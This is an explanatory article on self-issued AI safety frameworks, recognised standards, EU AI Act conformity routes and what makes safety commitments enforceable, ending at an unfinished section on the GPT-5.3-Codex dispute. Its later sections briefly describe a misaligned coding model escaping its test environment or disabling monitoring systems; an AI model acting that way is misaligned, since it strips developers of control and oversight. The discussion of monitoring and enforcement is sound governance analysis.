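# Self-Issued AI Safety Standards: Enforcement, Audit and Liability

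## What a safety standard is and who may issue one

A safety standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, process or organisation to protect people from harm. Engineers and regulators have long relied on such standards for water pipes, electrical appliances and radio transmitters. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have published safety requirements for their own models. These are self-issued standards, which come from the organisation that will follow them or from a private body without official recognition. A recognised standard comes from an established standards body or has been given a stated legal effect by a law or regulator. The difference matters most after an accident, when courts, regulators and customers have to decide how much weight to give the document and who is responsible for the harm.

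### Specification, standard, policy, law

A specification states what a thing must be or do, precisely enough for someone to check. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a water pipe as an example. The specification sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for whether a sample passes, but leaves the choice of material to the maker.

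The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard narrowly, as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous use and with which compliance is voluntary. The recognised bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union, the European organisations on an official list, and the national bodies that member states notify to the European Commission.

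A law binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese law and standard that work together. The law, the Interim Measures of August 2023, requires providers of generative AI models that could sway public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before release. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is a recommended text of April 2025 that gives concrete criteria for such assessments across 31 categories of risk.

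A policy is an organisation's own statement of how it intends to act, and the organisation can rewrite it. For example, the board of the AI company Anthropic approved the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and can approve changes to it.

Anyone may publish a document and call it a standard. The European definition applies only for the purposes of the Regulation, so it does not restrict how the word is used elsewhere. An older ISO and IEC definition, which Carnahan and Phelps quote, requires consensus and the approval of a recognised body, but it does not prohibit anyone from using the word more loosely. The definition they take from a 1995 US statute concerns content (rules, test methods, terminology, labelling) and, as they give it, does not limit who may write a standard. A start-up could publish three pages as the "Global AI Safety Standard", and the title alone would neither break a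 rule nor bind anybody. Legal force has to come from outside the document, as when legislators refer to it in a statute or parties write it into a contract.

Some private documents are meant for other organisations to follow. Zhang and colleagues report that the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers in general. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A developer that adopts it takes on requirements written by others, but neither the law nor a standards body backs them.

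### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Its usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed.

In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the thing being assessed does the checking. The work is still first-party if a consultant does it on the organisation's behalf and under its control. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the result. ISO/IEC include buyers, consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result. For example, a developer that tests its own model before release is a first-party assessor, a hospital group that tests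 the model before buying it is a second-party assessor, and a laboratory that tests it with no stake on either side is a third-party assessor.

ISO/IEC 17000 defines a "specified requirement" as a stated need or expectation and does not limit who may state it, so an independent body can assess a company against the company's own document. The body's independence does not improve the document. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is electrical safety but the standard covers only the cord, even an honest tester will leave the heating element unexamined.

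Audit, certification and accreditation are different things, though people often use the words loosely. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria set beforehand. The earlier edition of ISO/IEC 17000, which Carnahan and Phelps quote, included "independent" in its definition of an audit. The word was removed in the 2020 edition, which describes an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively. A company's own staff can therefore audit it, so the claim "we audited the model" doesn't establish that anyone outside the company was involved.

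Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that the evidence, which may include an audit, shows the requirements are met. It usually applies for a fixed period and scope. When the provider makes the same statement about itself, it is called a declaration or self-declaration. Accreditation is confirmation by an authoritative body that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration does something close to this when it recognises private laboratories that test workplace products, and it continues to audit them afterwards. But an accreditor's authority need not come from government. ISO/IEC list contracts and market acceptance as other possible sources, so the word "accredited" does not identify the source of the accreditor's authority.

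Even a certificate from an accredited certifier has limited legal meaning. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the assurance it conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's own declaration generally suits cases where the consequences of failure are low, or where there are suitable penalties for bad products or ways of taking them off the market. AI developers mostly vouch for themselves, even on risks they describe as catastrophic. By that rule of thumb, the case for relying on their word depends on the penalties and the means of withdrawing their products.

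### The parties and the legal routes

Disputes over an AI safety standard can involve three parties. The developer builds the model or system. EU law calls the developer the provider when it places the system on the market. The deployer uses the system in its own work or offers it to customers. The certifier, if there is one, is the independent body that issued a certificate. One firm can be both developer and deployer, as when an AI company runs its own chatbot.

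Suppose a hospital gives its doctors an AI dosing assistant that an outside body has certified, and a patient dies after the assistant recommends the wrong dose. This could have four kinds of legal consequences.

- A regulator's penalty is a fine or an order that a public authority imposes for breaking a statute or regulation. The money normally goes to the state and not to the patient's family.
- A contract claim belongs to someone who received a binding promise. If the developer promised the hospital that the assistant met a named standard, and it did not, the hospital can sue for its loss.
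- A negligence claim needs no contract. The family would have to show that the developer, the hospital or the certifier owed the patient a duty, fell below the standard of care (the caution that a court expects of a reasonable company in the same position) and thereby caused the death.
- A product liability claim turns on the product more than on anyone's conduct. The family would have to show that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the death, often without proving that the maker was careless.

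Breaching a self-issued standard can lead to any of these only if someone first connects the standard to a statute, a promise, a duty or a defect.

### How AI developers came to write their own

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It credited the general idea to ARC Evals (now METR), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, through misuse or by acting autonomously against its designers' intent. It centred on a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program was at level 1. Anthropic put its own model Claude at level 2, for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful in practice.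 Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show low-level autonomy. Level 4 was not yet defined, and Anthropic committed to writing safety measures for it before any of its models reached level 3.

The policy implied that Anthropic would have to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its models outgrew its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Nobody outside the company had imposed this requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, described the policy as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". Anthropic hoped others would follow, and wrote at the launch that adoption across the leading laboratories might start a "race to the top" in safety.

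OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Governments then took up the idea, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 the UK Government announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its models, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and what it would do to stay below that point. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the deadline for publication as the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

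METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten months after the deadline, the other eight of the twenty signatories still lacked a policy that METR counts. Six had published nothing of the kind, according to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Most risk management of this kind was still voluntary in early 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though California had by then begun to require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

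### What a frontier AI framework contains

Companies give these documents various titles, including scaling policy, preparedness framework and risk management framework. The general term is frontier AI framework, meaning a document in which a developer of the most capable models states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Pistillo finds that these frameworks have two main components. The company defines the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous without extra protection, and it commits to adding that protection, or stopping, if those conditions arise.

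The conditions are usually capability thresholds, which describe something a model might be able to do. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR excerpts has two tiers. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards must then also apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Anthropic's nearest equivalent at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. That threshold covers more kinds of weapon, includes deployment, and doesn't specify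 a 2021 baseline. Two companies could therefore test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it had met a threshold.

METR sorted the contents of the twelve documents into nine elements and counted how many companies had each.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
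| Full elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often to test, before and after release | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and behaviour that block dangerous use | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When to hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When to stop building the model | 8 |
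| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How the policy itself may change | 12 |

The count records only whether an element is present, not how strong it is. All twelve companies promise safeguards, oversight and updates, but fewer make promises that could force them to give up a product. According to METR, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. That alone does not breach the Seoul commitments, because a footnote there, which Pistillo quotes, lets companies define thresholds by deployment context instead.

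The standards also cover different risks. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common concerns, but Cohere's document deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination, which are closer to ordinary product safety. Governance sections typically name who decides. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews and approves the descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm. At Anthropic in 2023, the board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies are part of the company and can act quickly. Anthropic issued the third version of what it calls a "voluntary framework" in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July.

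## How recognised standards differ from self-issued ones

The worth of an AI company's claim to meet a safety standard depends partly on who wrote the standard and who checked the company against it. People often confuse these two facts. An outside audit does not make a company's own document official, and a company that vouches for itself may be following rules that someone else wrote, as the cases in this table illustrate.

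| Who wrote the standard | The company checks itself | An independent body checks |
|---|---|---|
| The company, or a private body without recognition | OpenAI tests a new model against its own Preparedness Framework | METR reviews a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models |
| A recognised standards body or a public authority | A carmaker certifies that its cars meet US federal safety standards | A certifier audits a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI |

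The METR case is only an approximate fit because METR's October 2025 review covered Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of sabotage, which is narrower than checking whether Anthropic had followed its whole policy.

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the US government writes the safety standards for cars and must state them in objective terms. No official approves a new model before it goes on sale, but the manufacturer must certify that each vehicle complies and attach a label to it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys cars, tests them, and can order a recall or seek civil penalties if they fail. A manufacturer also breaks the law if it certifies a car when reasonable care would have given it reason to know that the certificate was false.

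An AI developer that hires an auditor to assess it against its own framework has a more independent check than that carmaker does. But the developer can rewrite a threshold before the auditor arrives, whereas the carmaker can't relax the braking standard when a new model falls short of it. Cars also meet the condition that Carnahan and Phelps set for relying on a supplier's word, since the government can punish a false certificate and get the product off the road.

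### Two cases that are hard to place

A private body might write a standard, get no official recognition for it, and sell certificates to companies that pass. Because the body is independent of those companies, this case belongs in the upper-right box with the outside auditor, but it fits awkwardly there. An auditor checking Anthropic against Anthropic's policy has little reason to defend the policy. A body that certifies companies to its own standard has good reason to defend that standard, because admitting a gap would reduce the value of every certificate it has already sold.

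An organisation that tests products against its own standards can earn trust without government recognition. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, began in 1894 with backing from insurers and published its first safety standard in 1903, long before any federal agency recognised it. The insurers paid claims for fire damage, so they had a reason to want strict tests. An AI certifier whose only income is fees from the companies it certifies would lack that incentive, so a buyer should ask who loses money if a certificate is wrong.

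A company that says it "aligns with" the NIST AI Risk Management Framework is even harder to classify. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the framework in January 2023 after public workshops and public comment on drafts. Following it is voluntary, though a few US state statutes reward companies that do. Its advice is grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST states in the framework that the actions are not a checklist and that the document does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

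The framework's authorship is clear, but compliance with it is hard to check. NIST doesn't certify companies, and the framework has no pass mark that an assessor could use to fail one. A company that says it "aligns with" the framework may have worked through every outcome and recorded what it did, or someone in its legal department may only have read the document. The claim belongs outside the table until the company states which outcomes it has adopted, how it tests for them and what level of risk it accepts. Those statements form the company's own specification, and anyone checking the company will rely on that specification more than on NIST's text.

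### What recognition adds

One difference is that recognised standards follow a set procedure. The European Union's Regulation on standardisation requires the European standards bodies to encourage small firms, consumer groups, environmental groups and trade unions to take part. The drafters work by consensus, which means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, though agreement need not be unanimous. Drafts go out for public consultation, which is open to "all interested parties" according to *Standards in support of AI Act*, a CEN-CENELEC presentation for EU governments. The standards bodies review each standard after publication, normally at least every five years.

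A company may choose to put its framework through some of this process. Anthropic could invite comments on a draft of its policy, for example, but nobody could require it to answer them. It can also revise the policy much faster than a standards committee could, and outsiders have no formal way to slow it down.

Recognition can also give a standard legal effect, but a good procedure does not bring this automatically. ISO/IEC 42001 came from two of the recognised international bodies. Yet the European Commission, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, reported that it had found the standard unsuitable for showing compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 17 requires certain AI providers to run a quality management system. The Commission objected that the standard and the Act differ in their aims and in what they mean by "risk".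 In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, typically on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm, so a company could manage risk well in ISO's sense and still injure people.

### The European route to legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested in support of a particular law. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software for screening job applicants. A harmonised standard gets its legal effect in steps.

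1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. For AI it asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC) in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced the request in 2025. European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
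2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend, explain the law and point out problems, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. The national bodies put each draft out for public enquiry and vote on it.
4. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and its own request. Its checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
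5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover.
6. From then on, Article 40 of the Act gives a presumption of conformity to systems that comply with the standard, as far as the standard covers the requirement in question.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. If a company that sells hiring software follows a cited standard on logging, a regulator who thinks its logs are inadequate has to show that they breach the Act. A competitor that follows its own logging standard may also be within the law, since harmonised standards are voluntary, but it has to show this without the presumption.

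A standard gives companies no presumption of conformity until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so a company that follows a draft gets none. Even after publication, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The standards the Commission has requested concern high-risk systems. The Commission has endorsed a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, including those that frontier AI frameworks cover, but it describes the presumption of conformity as "unique to harmonised standards". A developer's own rules on biological weapons, for example, therefore have no equivalent among harmonised European standards.

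### When a provider may assess itself

Article 43 of the Act settles who does the checking, and the answer depends mostly on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. For seven of them, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI. It has three parts:

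- The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
- It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.
- It verifies that the way it designed the system, and the way it will monitor the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which manufacturers use to declare that their goods meet EU law. No outsider has to examine the system first, whether or not the provider has used a harmonised standard. For hiring software, the standard therefore affects only how hard it is to prove compliance.

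The eighth area is biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, and here a standard can change who checks the system. A provider that has applied harmonised standards in full, or the "common specifications" that the Commission may write in their place, can choose internal control. A provider that has not done so, or has none to apply, must follow the Annex VII procedure, which requires a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can ask for the training data and run its own tests. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for at most four years and continues to audit the provider. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

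When a product already has its own EU safety law, high-risk AI inside it follows the procedure in that law. The hospital's dosing assistant, for example, would probably count as medical device software in a class that needs a notified body.

A provider can thus lose the option of assessing itself when standards are missing. According to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post on the AI delay, for example, nearly all makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive notified bodies to meet certain cybersecurity duties until the EU harmonised the EN 18031 standards in 2025.

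### The delay, and what exists so far

CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the AI standards by August 2025. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Leon Smith attributes the delay partly to the unusually large and diverse committee and partly to the subject. The EU had asked for standards on matters where engineers had no settled practice. The second cause seems more serious, because holding meetings faster wouldn't give the committee the tests that still have to be invented.

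The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that they start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final deadline in either case (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, European Parliament, 2026). The small-business association SME United wanted to tie the start to standards, while CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay itself.

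Legislators chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The law firm Cooley sets out the new timetable and says the main reason for the longer of the two deferrals is that the standards were late.

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
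| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, the duties will apply anyway and providers will have no presumption of conformity to rely on. The Commission's proposal carried the same risk because it had final deadlines. A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without the new obligations, as long as it doesn't materially change the design.

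EN 18286, on quality management systems, has completed the whole route. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard with that status in December 2026.

EN 18286 covers one of the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying "This standard changes everything". The standard deals with how a provider organises its work: governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It does not specify how accurate or robust a product has to be. A company selling face recognition could comply fully with EN 18286 and still lack some of the standards it needs to assess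 itself.

Most of the rest were still drafts in the summer. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, reports 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The drafts included the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the committee's work on inclusiveness. Its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the risk management draft had gone to the Commission with a revised scope before its public enquiry.

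### Objections to the recognised route

The obvious complaint about recognised standards is that they take too long to produce, in AI as in other fields. Leon Smith notes that the revision of Europe's cement standard has taken more than a decade. CEN and CENELEC responded to the problem in October 2025 by letting AI drafts be published after a favourable enquiry vote, without the usual separate formal vote. This saves time by removing a stage at which national bodies could still have stopped a poor text. In October 2026 the Commission went further and proposed changes to the whole standardisation system. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), these would make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation. The Commission could also write common specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no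 plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance instead.

Speed is the best argument for self-issued standards. Anthropic had a policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023, almost a year before the AI Act came into force. A company can add a safeguard within weeks of discovering a new danger, but it can also drop one just as quickly. Recognised standards are set by committees, whose slowness protects the public against safeguards being dropped that quickly.

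Critics also object that industry dominates the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies had too much weight in JTC 21 and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission answered that the work needs technical expertise, that companies are the main users of the standards, and that it funds consumer, environmental, small-business and trade union groups to take part. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

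The questionnaire is weak evidence. The Commission admits that it holds no official statistics on this, and that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Even a reliable headcount would not show how much influence each group has, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting while a charity's expert may manage only a few. Still, a self-issued framework offers outsiders no seats, whereas Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management.

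The last objection is that people have to pay to read rules with legal effect. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an online shop's page for EN 18286, offers the text as a paid download. Developers publish their frontier AI frameworks for free on their websites, so self-issued documents are better on this point.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have weakened the case for keeping harmonised standards behind a paywall. *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, concerned a Dublin building whose floors and walls cracked because the stone beneath contained pyrite and swelled. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that a harmonised standard, though written by a private body, forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official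 Journal, so the Court has the power to interpret it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was fit for its purpose.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, holding that there was an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law. The same reasoning should now cover EN 18286, so readers can ask the Commission for a copy. The judgment doesn't oblige the standards bodies to stop selling copies.

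The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect, so the public interest that the Court identified does not extend to them, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This fits the Court's reasoning, which rested on legal effect. Under this reading, the public can comment during the public enquiry but has no right to the text until after the important choices have been made. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the level of openness, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to take steps to improve the transparency of the bodies drafting the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

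## What makes a safety specification enforceable

A safety specification is enforceable when someone outside the company can show that a particular party broke it and can make that party bear a consequence. A standard can be recognized without being enforceable. For example, no company can breach NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because following it is voluntary. A company can meet five conditions for enforceability through good drafting alone: a named party, mandatory language, a clear trigger, a stated test and a fixed version. The other three conditions are evidence, an enforcer and a sanction, which depend on institutions outside the document.

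### Conditions in the text

A safety specification has to name the party it binds. Many frameworks use only "we". When a group of companies splits its research, sales and European business between separate legal entities, each entity can then claim after an accident that another was responsible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, avoids this problem by naming OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice.

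The wording also has to be mandatory. Standards drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission, so a company that ignores a "should" has not violated the standard. OpenAI writes in the same framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it would comply even if it never consulted an external expert.

Qualifiers can weaken a firm verb just as much. OpenAI estimates risks using a system of tiers "where appropriate and practicable". In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not assigned a tier to any major model released since May (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It could argue that tiers were not practicable for those models,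 and nothing in the text would let anyone test that claim.

Many safety duties apply only after a certain event, such as a model gaining a dangerous ability. Two people looking at the same facts should agree on whether that event has occurred. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay on the Midas Project's findings, describes a Google commitment that fails this test. Google promised new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most people would call that increase material, but the promise contains no figure, so Google could decide for itself whether the update qualified. When the Midas Project asked about new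 evaluations, Google first answered that the existing ones applied, and then that it had run additional ones.

A stated test needs a version, a procedure and a pass mark, or the company can choose them after seeing the results. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks for a model to attack, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. Requiring success every time would give very different results. The test version can also affect the results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, GPT-5.2-Codex passed a scenario called Leaked Token and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it. But OpenAI had patched an unintended weakness in the scenario between the two tests, so the results may not be comparable.

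Finally, the text needs a fixed version and rules for changing it. Otherwise a company that is about to break a rule can rewrite it first. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making them, so outsiders could be judging the company by a text it replaced up to 30 days earlier.

Exceptions can let a company weaken its safety standard without amending it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Outsiders can easily check for an announcement, but the framework leaves the judgment about overall risk to OpenAI.

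### Conditions in institutions

Even a well-drafted clause is of little use if only the company can see the test results. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, and the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex is partly a summary of a longer internal report. This is reasonable, because a full account of safeguards against hacking would help hackers. An auditor or regulator could read the confidential version, but only with a right to obtain it.

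Even a state government may struggle to get evidence. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

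Someone must also have the authority to enforce the specification. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its Preparedness Framework and promises to investigate, but the company is then enforcing the rules against itself. SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, gives enforcement to the state's Attorney General. An outside group such as the Midas Project can publicly accuse a company, but it has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

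The sanction has to be large enough to affect whether the company complies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. For a company of that size, delaying a major release by a week could easily cost more than the fine. An order to withdraw a model would be a much stronger deterrent.

### Rewriting a vague commitment

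Suppose a company called Example AI promises, "We will appropriately monitor our most capable models when we use them internally." Nobody could prove a breach of this promise. The company can make it testable in six steps.

1. Name the party. "Example AI, Inc." replaces "we".
2. Make the duty mandatory. "Shall monitor" replaces "will appropriately monitor", because "appropriately" would let the company decide how much monitoring is enough.
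3. Fix the trigger. "Most capable models" becomes any model that reaches a stated score on a named test. An untested model counts as having reached it, so the company gains nothing by skipping the test.
4. Define the duty and how to test it. "Monitor" could mean reading the logs a week later. The new text requires software that checks actions before they take effect, and sets a pass mark for that software.
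5. Freeze the version. The company deposits the tests with an outside auditor and gives notice of changes.
6. Create evidence. The company keeps the results and must hand them over on request.

The finished clause might read:

> Example AI, Inc. shall monitor every new model that solves at least 8 of the 15 scenarios in Test Set A, or that the company has not yet tested on Test Set A. One success in 16 attempts counts as solving a scenario. This duty applies whether or not the model can work autonomously for long periods, and it begins before more than 100 people at the company can use the model. The monitoring software shall check each action before it takes effect, and shall block at least 95 of the 100 harmful actions in Test Set B in a trial run by staff who did not build the software. Test Sets A and B are the versions deposited with the company's auditor on 4 January 2027. The company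 shall publish any change to this clause 90 days before it takes effect, and no change shall apply to a model already in use. The company shall keep all test results for five years and give them to the auditor within ten working days of a request.

The numbers are only illustrative, and a real company would need evidence to justify them. The clause also depends on the quality of Test Set B, which could leave out the most dangerous kind of action, just as the coffee-pot standard left out the heating element.

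The clause still has no enforcer and no penalty for a breach. Example AI could write it into its contracts and let customers cancel and claim a refund after a breach, or legislators could set a fine for breaching it. Until one of them does, the auditor can report a breach but can't make the company act.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

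OpenAI used three tests: professional hacking puzzles, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, and the Cyber Range. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three. In the Cyber Range it passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI cautioned that strong results on all three tests do not prove that a model is High. The company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

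The rating came with safeguards against misuse by customers, including refusal training, automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. The argument was instead about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous inside OpenAI itself, for example by escaping its test environment or disabling its monitoring systems.

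The disputed passage is in a table in the Preparedness Framework, with columns for the High cybersecurity threshold, the associated risks, and the safeguards. In the safeguards column, OpenAI writes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies this to "large-scale" use of the model inside the company. OpenAI does not mention autonomy there, but in the risks column it explains that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control all the other risks. Long-range autonomy means carrying out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

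The Midas Project read the table as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had that rating and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. Nolan (2026) reported both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

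If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it met the standard. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before they took effect. The company acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

#### Which reading is better

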